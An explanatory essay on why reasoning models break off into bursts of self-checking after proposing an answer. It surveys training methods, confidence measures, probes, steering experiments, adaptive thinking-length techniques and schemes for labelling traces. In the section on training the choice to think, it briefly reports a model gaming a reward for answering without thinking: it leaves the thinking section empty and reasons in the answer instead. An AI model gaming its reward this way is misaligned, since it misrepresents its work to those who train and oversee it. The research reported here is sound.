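# Why reasoning models start long bursts of self-checking after doubt or error

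## Reasoning models and the behaviour to be explained

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 what such models could do, but OpenAI did not release its traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 with visible traces, so outsiders could begin to study them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, on a simple mathematics problem. GPT-4o followed one approach to the end without checking its work, while R1 tried several approaches and repeatedly rechecked its results.

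That going back is the behaviour to be explained. Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24. It may reply in two lines:

> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68.
> The answer is 408.

On another attempt at the same question, the same model may write something longer, like this invented trace:

| Text of the trace | What it is |
|---|---|
| 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, so the answer is 398. | Answer proposal |
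| Wait, | Revision marker |
| let me check that. 17 × 23 is 391, and one more 17 makes 408, not 398. | Verification |
| So 58 was wrong: 17 × 4 is 68. | Backtracking |
| 340 + 68 = 408, so the answer is 408. | Second answer proposal |
| Let me make sure. 24 × 10 is 240, 24 × 7 is 168, and together they make 408. Yes. | Verification that changes nothing |

Everything after the first row is a burst, meaning a stretch of extended reasoning that begins where the model had answered or could have answered. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer proposal as a sentence that contains an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop within the next sentence or two. "Maybe the answer is 398" does not count, because it is only a hedged guess. Cheng and colleagues found that 84 to 89%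 of traces from three openly released models contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping.

A model verifies when it tests a result while still keeping it, and backtracks when it abandons a result, a step or a whole approach. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues detect backtracking by the word that follows an answer proposal ("Wait", "But", "Hmm"), so they also count checks that change nothing. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a return to an earlier point after a path has proved wrong. The narrower sense is the useful one for asking what triggers a burst, because the wider sense would not distinguish the fourth row of the table from the last.

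### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

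So a burst can start without a separate decision to think harder. At the end of "so the answer is 398." the model assigns some probability to "Wait", some to the token that closes the working, and the rest to everything else. Explaining what sets off a burst therefore means explaining what raises the probability of "Wait" and similar words at that point, which varies. In the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected, one of these words came next after at least half of the answer proposals that were followed by another in the same trace, but after about 2% or fewer of the final proposals.

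Training sets the probabilities in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds. A base model given only a question may continue with more questions instead of an answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and found that the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template framed the question as a conversation. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, perhaps because their training text contained questions followed by answers.

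Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. If these are reasoning traces, the model learns to respond to a question with a similar trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1's developers collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several responses to each question from an earlier version of the model and keeping the correct ones. In one example printed in the paper, the model derives a formula and then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." The steps are correct, and it keeps the formula. Fine-tuning on that text trains a model to write the check as well as the algebra.

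Reinforcement learning supplies no text to imitate. The model writes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives the reward in its simplest form, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes 16 attempts at a question and scores attempt i against the group:

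A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the score of the whole attempt, so in correct attempts, a check that fixed the answer gets the same score as a check that did nothing.

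GRPO divides an attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token of a long wrong attempt is penalised less than each token of a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards longer wrong answers, and that some of the growth in length during training may come from this effect rather than from better reasoning.

Zero-RL is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, this way. The prompt told the model to put its working between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and the model received equally weighted rewards for accuracy and for following this format. The prompt did not mention checking, and neither reward was given for it. After proposing an answer, the model could either write the tag that closes the working or carry on into a burst of self-checking.

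### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made reasoning models' use of the word "wait" widely known. Its developers reported a "sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait'" during training and called it an "aha moment". They first described the model in January 2025 and repeated the account in *Nature* that September (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025).

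In *DeepSeek-R1*, three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count of these words in the model's outputs rose five- to sevenfold over 10,400 training steps. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the developers also doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. Longer outputs have more room for every word, so part of the late rise may be due to length.

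The developers singled out a passage in which the model works on an equation with nested square roots, √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree polynomial. After some lines that the published excerpt omits, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts over from the original equation. The developers took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink. But the algebra printed before the interruption is correct, the new attempt begins with the same squaring step, and the excerpt ends before that attempt reaches an answer. The excerpt alone therefore does not show whether the model had found anything wrong. Later work has questioned the episode. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" mostly to training data, and *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning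 Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) finds that changes of strategy in mid-trace seldom improve accuracy.

### Measuring doubt

To test whether doubt sets off a burst, one needs a measure of doubt other than the word "wait". Two common measures come straight from the next-token probabilities. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability at one step:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

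The entropy is 1 bit when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and about 0.08 bits when one has 99% and the other 1%. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro average the entropy separately over the working and the final answer.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of faulty requests that language models send to outside programs, treats higher perplexity as lower confidence and therefore as a warning of possible error.

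Both measures depend on wording as much as substance. A model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities while it is almost certain of 408. This may be why Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of a sentence that proposes an answer and whether the model stopped there. They instead measured stated confidence. After a proposed answer, they inserted the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9, then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

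Other methods look inside the network. As a model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from that list, for instance whether an answer is correct. In its usual form it computes

p(error) = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A successful probe establishes that the information is there. It does not establish that the model makes any use of it.

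Steering tests whether a model uses a signal found in its activations. Cheng and colleagues took 100 answer proposals with high stated confidence and 100 with low, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted the low average from the high one. The resulting direction in activation space is their estimate of latent confidence, meaning how the model internally distinguishes answers it rates as sure from those it rates as unsure. An experimenter can add this direction to the activations or subtract it while the model writes, and see whether "wait" becomes rarer or more common.

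A probe can read a property from a model's activations even when steering along the probe's direction does not change the related behaviour. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that a probe could read a problem's difficulty from every layer of the models it tested. Steering the activations of one of them, a Qwen model, by two standard deviations along the probe's direction shifted the probe's readings in later layers but did not change the length of the model's reasoning.

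### The question, and three things to keep apart

There are three possible explanations for why a model stops at one answer proposal and starts a burst of self-checking at another. On the low-confidence view, the model has an internal estimate of its confidence and keeps writing while that estimate is too low. On the error-detection view, the activations register a particular mistake already in the trace, and the burst targets that mistake. On the habit view, the model has learned from its training data that this kind of text tends to continue with a check, so it writes one whether or not anything is wrong.

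These views are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because hard questions, model uncertainty and detected mistakes often occur together.

Difficulty is a property of the question, fixed before the model starts writing. 17 × 24 is an easy problem even if one attempt at it goes badly. A long trace doesn't require a hard question either, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 still reasons excessively on simple ones. Uncertainty is a state of the model at a given moment. It can be high on an easy question, or low on a hard one that the model confidently gets wrong. There is some evidence that models represent the two differently. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a difficulty probe with the entropy of the first token, controlling for prompt length and topic, and found that the probe carried information that the entropy lacked.

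*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared right and wrong traces on the same problem, which holds difficulty fixed. Its probe still gave the wrong traces higher error scores, by roughly half to four-fifths of a standard deviation, so activations can carry a sign of error that is not just a sign of a hard problem. However, the paper's subtitle calls that signal "diagnostic, not causal", and an experimenter's being able to find a mistake in the activations does not show that the model noticed it. In the sense relevant to bursts of self-checking, a model has noticed a mistake only if the mistake alters its activations and that alteration changes what it writes next.

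Noticing a mistake also differs in kind from being unsure. In the invented trace, a model that registers 17 × 4 = 58 as false could be entirely confident that the step is wrong, and a model can be unsure of an answer that contains no mistake. This distinction matters for the check that follows 408. The sum is easy and the slip is already corrected, so neither a hard question nor a real mistake can have prompted that check, though a false alarm might have. Lingering doubt or habit could also explain it, and the words of the trace would be the same for both.

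## When a model answers briefly and when it reasons at length

Many reasoning models reason at length on nearly everything, so we can't assume that a model would have stopped early if nothing had set off a burst. *MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote about 2,400 tokens per question and got 95.5% right. A version fine-tuned on short solutions wrote 534 tokens and got 92.9% right, so most of the original length added very little accuracy.

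Adding short solutions to the training data is not enough to make a model answer briefly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deep Reasoning*, fine-tuned a mathematics model on 220,000 long reasoning traces and 220,000 short solutions. When the prompt specified neither style, the model reasoned at length on 92.9% of a test set that included primary-school problems.

Reasoning models sometimes answer briefly, but researchers usually have to make them do so with an instruction, a forced first word or further training. These interventions are useful here because they make short answers the default, so researchers can see when a model reasons at length instead.

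### Resuming after the end of thinking

In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filled in the thinking section, the tagged space where a model normally writes its trace, for the model. They wrote one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", and then the closing tag, so the model's first token was already part of the answer. The prompt also asked the model to give its final answer immediately after a fixed phrase.

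The experiments used three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, the harder competition problems of MATH-500, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American olympiad-qualifying exam. Two of the models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, were trained with reinforcement learning. The third, here called Distill-14B, is a smaller model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

The models sometimes answered at once, but often they began to reason again in the space meant for the answer. Asked about the length of two carols, one model added up the times, wrote "Wait, let me check the total sum", got the same total and then answered. Zhu and colleagues counted a response as resumed thinking if it contained checks, reversals, alternative approaches or expressions of uncertainty. A clean textbook solution did not count, however many steps it had. GPT-4.1 labeled the responses first, and people then corrected the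 ambiguous labels. On a sample, independent human labels matched the final ones 98.2% of the time.

The table gives the number of questions on which each model resumed.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 30 of 1,319 (2.3%) | 84 of 500 (16.8%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Distill-14B | 74 of 1,319 (5.6%) | 254 of 500 (50.8%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| QwQ-32B | 349 of 1,319 (26.5%) | 382 of 500 (76.4%) | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |

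Qwen3-32B complied on 97.7% of the GSM8K questions but on only 40% of the AIME ones. All three models resumed reasoning more often as the problems got harder. But on the same easy questions, QwQ-32B resumed more than ten times as often as Qwen3-32B, so difficulty can't be the only cause. Training probably explains much of the gap, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 to work both with and without a thinking section.

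Zhu and colleagues then looked for signs, inside the model, of which way a response would go. Their first measure was the perplexity of the pre-filled sentence:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(i))

where N is the number of tokens in the sentence and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of them. Suppose the sentence had four tokens and that, after an easy question, the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. If a harder question halved two of those probabilities, the product would be 1/256 and the perplexity 4, which is 41% higher.

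Qwen3-32B's perplexity averaged 41.72% higher on questions where it resumed reasoning than on those it answered directly. The gap was 22.15% for QwQ-32B and 19.25% for Distill-14B. When GSM8K and MATH-500 were tested separately, the difference was statistically significant in five of six comparisons, all except Distill-14B on GSM8K. The AIME groups were too small to test, with QwQ-32B answering only two questions directly.

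Zhu and colleagues interpret high perplexity as hesitation to stop thinking. That interpretation is natural but not the only one possible, because the perplexity is measured on one fixed sentence, "I have finished thinking", and not on an answer. A model whose training traces were long for hard problems would assign that sentence a low probability right after a hard problem, even if it had no estimate of its own confidence.

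The second measure was attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing the current one, with weights that add up to 1. At the last token of the input, Distill-14B gave the question 18.8% of its attention when it was about to resume and 14.4% when it was not. The pre-filled thinking section got 44.2% and 51.0%, respectively. The other two models shifted the same way, with the question's share rising by about a quarter in QwQ-32B and a sixth in Qwen3-32B. The measure adds up attention over all the words of the question, so longer questions could account for part of this shift.

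Both measures come from the input alone, before the model has written any tokens. The model has no working yet in which to find a mistake, so error detection can't explain these signals. They must reflect something about the question, either that it looks hard or that the model is in doubt about answering it without working. A model that resumes reasoning may later make a mistake and catch it, but only after the difference has appeared.

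To see whether the resumed thinking helps, Zhu and colleagues tried to suppress it. On questions where a model had resumed thinking, they set its attention to the question to zero throughout the response, so the model had to rely on what it had computed while reading the prompt. This turned 111 responses into direct answers, of which only 54 were correct. The conversions made up 13.5 to 25.7% of the resumed GSM8K cases, depending on the model, and 4.3 to 6.5% of the MATH-500 cases. No AIME response changed.

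Masking attention to the question is a blunt intervention because it also stops the model from looking up the question's numbers. The direct answers that models gave without masking are better evidence. QwQ-32B was 51 percentage points less accurate when it answered directly than with full thinking, and Distill-14B was 25 points less accurate. Some of the wrong answers were close to correct, such as 16 litres instead of 15, or the point (15, −23) instead of (15, −29), and a quick check might have caught them.

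When the two models trained by reinforcement learning resumed thinking, their accuracy stayed close to its level with full thinking, and they used far fewer tokens. On the GSM8K questions where Qwen3-32B resumed, it was right 93.3% of the time, the same as with full thinking, and used 735 tokens instead of 4,104. When Distill-14B resumed, it was much less accurate than with full thinking on the same questions.

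### The first word

A much smaller change to the start of a trace has a comparable effect. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the shortest and longest MATH-500 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The 100 shortest averaged about 260 tokens and mostly opened with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged about 24,400 tokens and mostly opened with "Okay" or "Alright".

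The first word of the thinking section might only accompany a choice the model had already made in some other way. To test this, Lin and colleagues started the thinking section with "To" and let the model continue. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model used 5.4 times fewer tokens and kept 60% of its usual accuracy, while a 32-billion-parameter model used 3.3 times fewer and kept 68%. The first word therefore helps determine how long the model reasons.

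The opening words can affect the style of the whole response because each token conditions all the later ones. "To" leads into a worked solution, where "Wait" is rare, while "Okay, so I need to" leads into a rambling monologue, where it is common. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces the two styles to the training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned these smaller models on a mixture of outputs from R1, which backtracks, and from its ordinary model V3, which does not. Nothing in the data explains why a given question got one style or the other, so on this account the models learned to choose between them using weak and partly irrelevant cues.

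Models can choose the wrong style for a question. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models additions in unfamiliar number bases, which need care, and simpler questions about capital cities. By default, the models mostly answered the additions in the short style and the capital questions in the long one. Forcing a long-style opening such as "Okay" improved performance on the additions by up to 60%, and forcing a short-style opening such as "To" improved performance on the capital questions.

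One example is the sum 66 + 50 in base 7, where the answer is 146. When an 8-billion-parameter model's trace opened with "First", it added the columns and correctly found that it should write down 4 and carry 1 in the second column. But it then gave the total as 116 and ended its thinking without checking. When the trace opened with "Okay", the same model converted the numbers to base 10 and back, did the sum again directly in base 7, compared the results, went over the steps once more and answered 146.

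By contrast, when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of Greece, its longer response was wrong. A response that opened with "The" named Athens in its first sentence and ended soon after. When the model opened with "Okay", it first identified Athens as the capital, then wrote "Wait, but I think there's another city called Thessaloniki", went back and forth for several paragraphs and finally answered Thessaloniki.

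These two examples come from small models and were picked to illustrate a point, but they are hard to reconcile with any simple view of what triggers a burst. In the first, a real mistake set off no burst, and in the second, a long burst followed a correct answer. The second is also a problem for the view that low confidence is the trigger. The model wrote that it was "not certain" only in the version that began with "Okay", so the written doubt may have come with the style rather than caused it.

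### Training the choice at the first token

If so much depends on the opening, a developer can try to train only that part. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the choice of whether to reason to a single token. After the opening tag, the model writes either one line break and then a full reasoning trace, or a double line break and then immediately closes the thinking section.

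Training begins by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers in both modes, so that it can produce either. Then, for each training question, the model makes eight attempts in the long mode and eight in the short. The reward for each mode is its number of correct attempts, plus a small bonus for the short mode to favour saving effort. Training then compares this reward with the same mode's average over other questions and adjusts only the probability of the first token, which selects the mode. The rest of the trace is used only to score that choice.

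The method worked as intended on the smallest Qwen3 model tested. After the fine-tuning stage, the model thought at length on 69.8% of MATH-500 questions and 72.9% of the harder AIME 2024 questions, hardly distinguishing between the two. After the second stage, the figures were 31.8% and 93.8%. A model can therefore learn to predict difficulty from the question alone.

A model doesn't always learn to think at length more often on harder questions. Exaone4-1.2B, a model from Kim and colleagues' own laboratory at LG, thought at length on 25.5% of MATH-500 questions and 21.9% of the much harder AIME questions. Qwen3-8B did respond to difficulty, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 52.9%, compared with 74.4% when it always thought at length. Kim and colleagues checked in only one model whether the probability of choosing the short mode correlated with getting the answer right, and they found a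 weak correlation.

Wang and colleagues had earlier combined ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra training penalty on the first token, which selects the mode. They point out that the ordinary method optimises every token in a response together, so this token carries very little weight in a long trace. Their model reasoned at length on 39% of MATH-500 questions and on all of AIME 2024. On MATH-500, it was two points less accurate than a model that always reasoned at length.

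Training with rewards alone can also fail. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes a model that had learned both modes and then, under unmodified GRPO, quickly stopped thinking on every question, easy or hard. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes the opposite failure. When training gives a higher reward for correct answers without thinking, a model can earn it by leaving the thinking section empty and reasoning in the answer. Something similar may happen without that incentive. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 5,646 tokens on AIME 2024 with its thinking section closed, so an empty thinking section is poor evidence that a model has answered briefly.

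### Switching within an answer

A reasoning style chosen at the first token applies to the whole response, although most solutions mix hard steps with routine ones. Lu and colleagues built a system that can change style partway through. They trained a small set of additional weights on short solutions. The model writes concisely when these weights are on and reasons as usual when they are off. A separate program turns them on or off based on the model's confidence in its recent tokens.

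At each step the program takes the k most probable next tokens and computes

c = −(1/k) Σ ln p(j)

where p(j) is the probability of the j-th candidate. Oddly for a formula of this shape, a higher value means more confidence. With two candidates at 0.5 each, c is 0.69. With one at 0.99 and the other at 0.01, c is 2.31, because the improbable runner-up contributes a large term.

Because c is noisy from token to token, the program averages it over the last 16 tokens. When the average falls below a lower threshold, the program switches to full reasoning, deletes those 16 tokens and has the model write the passage again. When the average rises above a slightly higher threshold, the program switches back. c tended to be low during planning, checking and key calculations, and high during routine arithmetic and summaries.

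Across four models and four benchmarks, this switching shortened responses by 13 to 49% with about the same accuracy. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% when full reasoning began at points of low confidence, 43.7% when it began at random points, and 38.3% when it began at points of high confidence. Responses were of similar length in all three cases, so the difference in scores came from where the full reasoning began. Switching whenever the model wrote "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" gave 60.2%, which suggests that these words mark places where more thought helps, though less reliably than low token confidence does.

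Here an outside program reads the model's token confidence and acts on it, so these results don't show that a model starts a burst on its own when its confidence drops. Token confidence also differs from latent confidence, the direction in the activations described earlier.

### Models that set their own thinking length

Some commercial models now set the length of their own reasoning for each request. According to *Steering thinking*, a page in Anthropic's 2026 developer documentation for Claude, the model may think at length, briefly or not at all, depending on the request's complexity. It can also think between calls to outside tools.

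Developers influence how much Claude thinks through an effort setting with five levels. At "low", Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At "high", the default, it "almost always thinks", and at the two levels above that it always does. So here too, users have to ask for brevity. The setting is loose guidance and doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message also makes thinking less likely, though Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrase.

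The page attributes the choice to the complexity of the request, but it doesn't describe the internal signal or the training behind that choice. Outsiders can't infer these from the traces, because developers who use Claude see either a summary of its thinking or none of it, along with a count of the tokens used. They can measure how long Claude thought about a question, but they can't see whether it wrote "wait" or what came next.

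### What coding agents do with more reasoning

Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exposes its full reasoning. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it to study agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many turns. They ran the same tasks at four effort settings: none, low, high and max. The tasks included customer service, general tool use and SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in software projects.

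Raising effort from low to high increased the overall success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it from high to max brought no measurable gain, and 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same. Still, when a second language model judged which passages an agent could have done without, it kept an average of 66% of the reasoning written at max effort. Much of the extra reasoning was therefore plausible work that did not change the result.

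With reasoning turned off, the agent's visible messages and tool calls on SWE-bench Verified used about twelve times as many tokens as at low effort. As with the closed thinking sections, some of the work seems to have moved into the visible output.

Zeng and colleagues also sorted the reasoning into eight kinds of activity, such as planning, looking things up and drawing conclusions. Verification's share grew most with effort on the coding tasks, while retrieving information grew most in customer service and interpreting what the tools returned grew most in the general tool-use tasks. The share spent on drawing conclusions from information already at hand fell or stayed about the same on every kind of task.

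Verification here covers checks made before the agent has identified any problem, such as running a test. Diagnosing a failed test or abandoning an approach that has gone wrong counts as recovery, a separate category. So the largest shift on the coding tasks was towards checking work that the agent had not yet found to be faulty. Raising the effort setting was enough to produce this shift, with the model and tasks unchanged.

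## How much of a burst is checking and how much is revising

Zeng and colleagues counted verification separately from recovery. Other researchers separate the two differently or not at all, so their figures can differ even when the traces are similar. Whether checking and revising make up most of a burst therefore depends on how researchers classify its sentences and what total they use to calculate the shares.

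### The labelling schemes

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) linked a base model's habits to its later gains from reinforcement learning. Several schemes build on the four behaviours it describes. Verification is checking a candidate answer against the problem's requirements. Backtracking is explicitly abandoning a line of reasoning after recognising an error or a dead end, then trying another approach. Subgoal setting is splitting the problem into smaller targets. Backward chaining is starting from the desired result and working out what it would require. For example, a model that must make 24 out of four given numbers may note that 24 is 6 × 4 and look for a way to make 6.

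All four depart from plain step-by-step deduction, so they leave most of a trace unlabelled. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) added four categories to cover the rest: problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and non-productive steps. A step is non-productive if it repeats the answer, restates or re-derives something the model has already established, or fills space with commentary. This category borders on verification, because deriving a result again is also a common way to check it.

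In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) labeled single sentences and used the labels to find steering directions. Their six labels are initializing (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking. In their worked example, R1 tries to solve a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). R1 considers a city without residential buildings, "but that doesn't fit perfectly", and they label this sentence as example testing. They label the next sentence, in which R1 switches to the idea of something that displays cities, as backtracking. They label a later remark, "That might be a stretch, though", as uncertainty estimation.

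The separate label for stated doubt is useful here because a model can express doubt without checking or changing anything. But the scheme has no label for verification, so if a model redid a sum, an annotator would have to label it as deduction or example testing.

A codebook from 2026 does separate the two behaviours. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, sort every step into one of four kinds:

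| Label | What the step does |
|---|---|
| Propose | Explores a new idea, sets up a hypothesis or suggests another path |
| Deduce | Calculates, or draws a direct inference from what came just before |
| Verify | Pauses to double-check a result or condition, without yet abandoning it |
| Backtrack | Explicitly recognises an error or dead end and rejects the current path |

In this codebook, "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" mark a proposal. A model that moves from one idea to the next without explicitly rejecting the old one is therefore coded as proposing, although Venhoff and colleagues would probably code the same move as backtracking.

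*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns a trace into a graph. The method divides the trace into steps, some shorter than a sentence, and draws labelled links from earlier steps to later ones. A "verify" link leads from a step to the sentence that begins a check of it. An "attack" link leads to a later step that contradicts or corrects it, and a "support" link leads to a later step that reaches the same result independently. The start of a check and its outcome get separate labels, so an annotator doesn't have to decide whether a failed check counts as a check or a reversal.

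A fixed list of behaviours may miss some. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare traces from two reasoning models and propose features that told them apart. It added more features whenever a classifier built on them guessed the wrong source. For Qwen3 models of different sizes, the classifier was on average 11.7% more accurate with these features than with a fixed list based on Gandhi and colleagues' behaviours. One of the new features was repeating the same information, as when a small model kept restating that the net field inside a conductor is zero. On MATH-500 mathematics problems, however, the fixed list did about as well at telling all but the smallest models from the largest. Most of the evidence on bursts comes from mathematics, so the usual labels probably miss less in it than they would in evidence from other subjects.

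### One passage, three counts

The next table shows how much the choice of labels can affect the counts. It uses an invented trace of a model working out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The keyword count labels a sentence as backtracking if it opens with a revision marker. The other two counts differ only in how they label a failed check.

| Sentence | By keyword | Failed check is verification | Failed check is backtracking |
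|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53. | – | Forward | Forward |
| 2. Wait, let me test this method on the numbers from 1 to 15. | Backtracking | Verification | Verification |
| 3. The numbers that qualify are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which makes 7. | – | Verification | Verification |
| 4. The method gives 5 + 3 = 8, so it fails. | – | Verification | Backtracking |
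| 5. It counts 15 twice, so 53 is too high. | – | Verification | Backtracking |
| 6. I'll drop the plain sum and subtract the multiples of 15. | – | Backtracking | Backtracking |
| 7. There are 6 of them, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47. | – | Forward | Forward |
| 8. Hmm, let me make sure there are 6. | Backtracking | Verification | Verification |
| 9. They are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, so yes, 6. | – | Verification | Verification |
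| 10. The answer is 47. | – | Forward | Forward |
| **Verification : backtracking** | **0 : 2** | **6 : 1** | **4 : 3** |

The keyword count labels two sentences as reversals and none as checks. But both start checks, one that later fails (sentence 2) and one that succeeds (sentence 8). The count misses sentences 4 to 6, where the model gives up its first answer. Cheng and colleagues apply a similar rule only to the words right after a proposed answer, but that would pick out the same two sentences.

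The middle count uses Gandhi and colleagues' definition of verification, which includes rejecting an answer as well as confirming it. The last count follows Li and colleagues in treating the explicit recognition of an error as backtracking. In both counts, seven of the ten sentences are something other than forward reasoning, but the passage looks like almost pure checking under the middle count and like an even mix of checking and revising under the last.

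A strict reading of Li and colleagues' codebook would change the ratio again. They tell the annotator to judge only what the current step does, and a step that simply carries out a calculation counts as deduction. Sentences 3 and 9 would then be deduction, even though they do the actual checking. Only sentences 2 and 8, which announce the checks, would still count as verification, and the ratio would be 2 : 3. Most of the text of a long recalculation would also count as deduction.

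### How far to trust the labels

Traces are too long for people to label in bulk, so researchers mostly use another language model as the judge. Kou and colleagues tested two such judges against human experts on 60 sentences written by OLMo-3, an open model, some from before its zero-RL training and some from the end of it. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training agreed through discussion on which sentences revised something. The audit was blind, and the labeling software suggested no answers.

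| Labels from | Revisions before training | Revisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First model judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second model judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

According to the experts, revision became much more common during training, but according to the first judge, it became half as common. Both gave the same figure for the trained model, so they disagree only about the earlier version's text, where the first judge found revisions and the experts found almost none.

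The usual measure of agreement gave little warning of this. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

where p(o) is how often they agree and p(e) is how often they would agree by chance. If two labellers agree on 90% of sentences and chance alone would produce 80%, κ is 0.5. The first judge had a κ of 0.64 with the experts and the second had 0.71. The two values are close, but only one of the judges got the direction of the trend right. Kappa measures how many mistakes a judge makes, and a trend depends on whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one side of the comparison.

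The audit covers only 60 sentences, so a few different labels could change these percentages a lot. The percentages must be weighted estimates, since 1.3% of 60 sentences is less than one sentence. The experts also settled their labels together, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed working alone. The audit shows that a plausible judge can get a trend backwards, but not how often that happens.

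High accuracy can also mislead when the labels of interest are rare. Li and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched human experts on 92.5% of 200 randomly chosen steps. But verification and backtracking together made up less than 5% of the steps in their data, so a sample of 200 would contain fewer than ten. A judge that never used either label could still have scored about 95%. The 92.5% is therefore weak evidence that the judge can tell verification from backtracking, though it is good evidence that it can tell proposing from deducing.

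Lee and colleagues did more to establish that people can apply their scheme consistently. Two annotators independently labelled each of 31 traces. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the links between them. Language models labelled steps more reliably than links, which in this scheme include verification and correction. Against the human labels, the best model's F1 score, which combines how many of the true cases it finds with how many of its findings are true, was 0.87 for steps and 0.65 for links.

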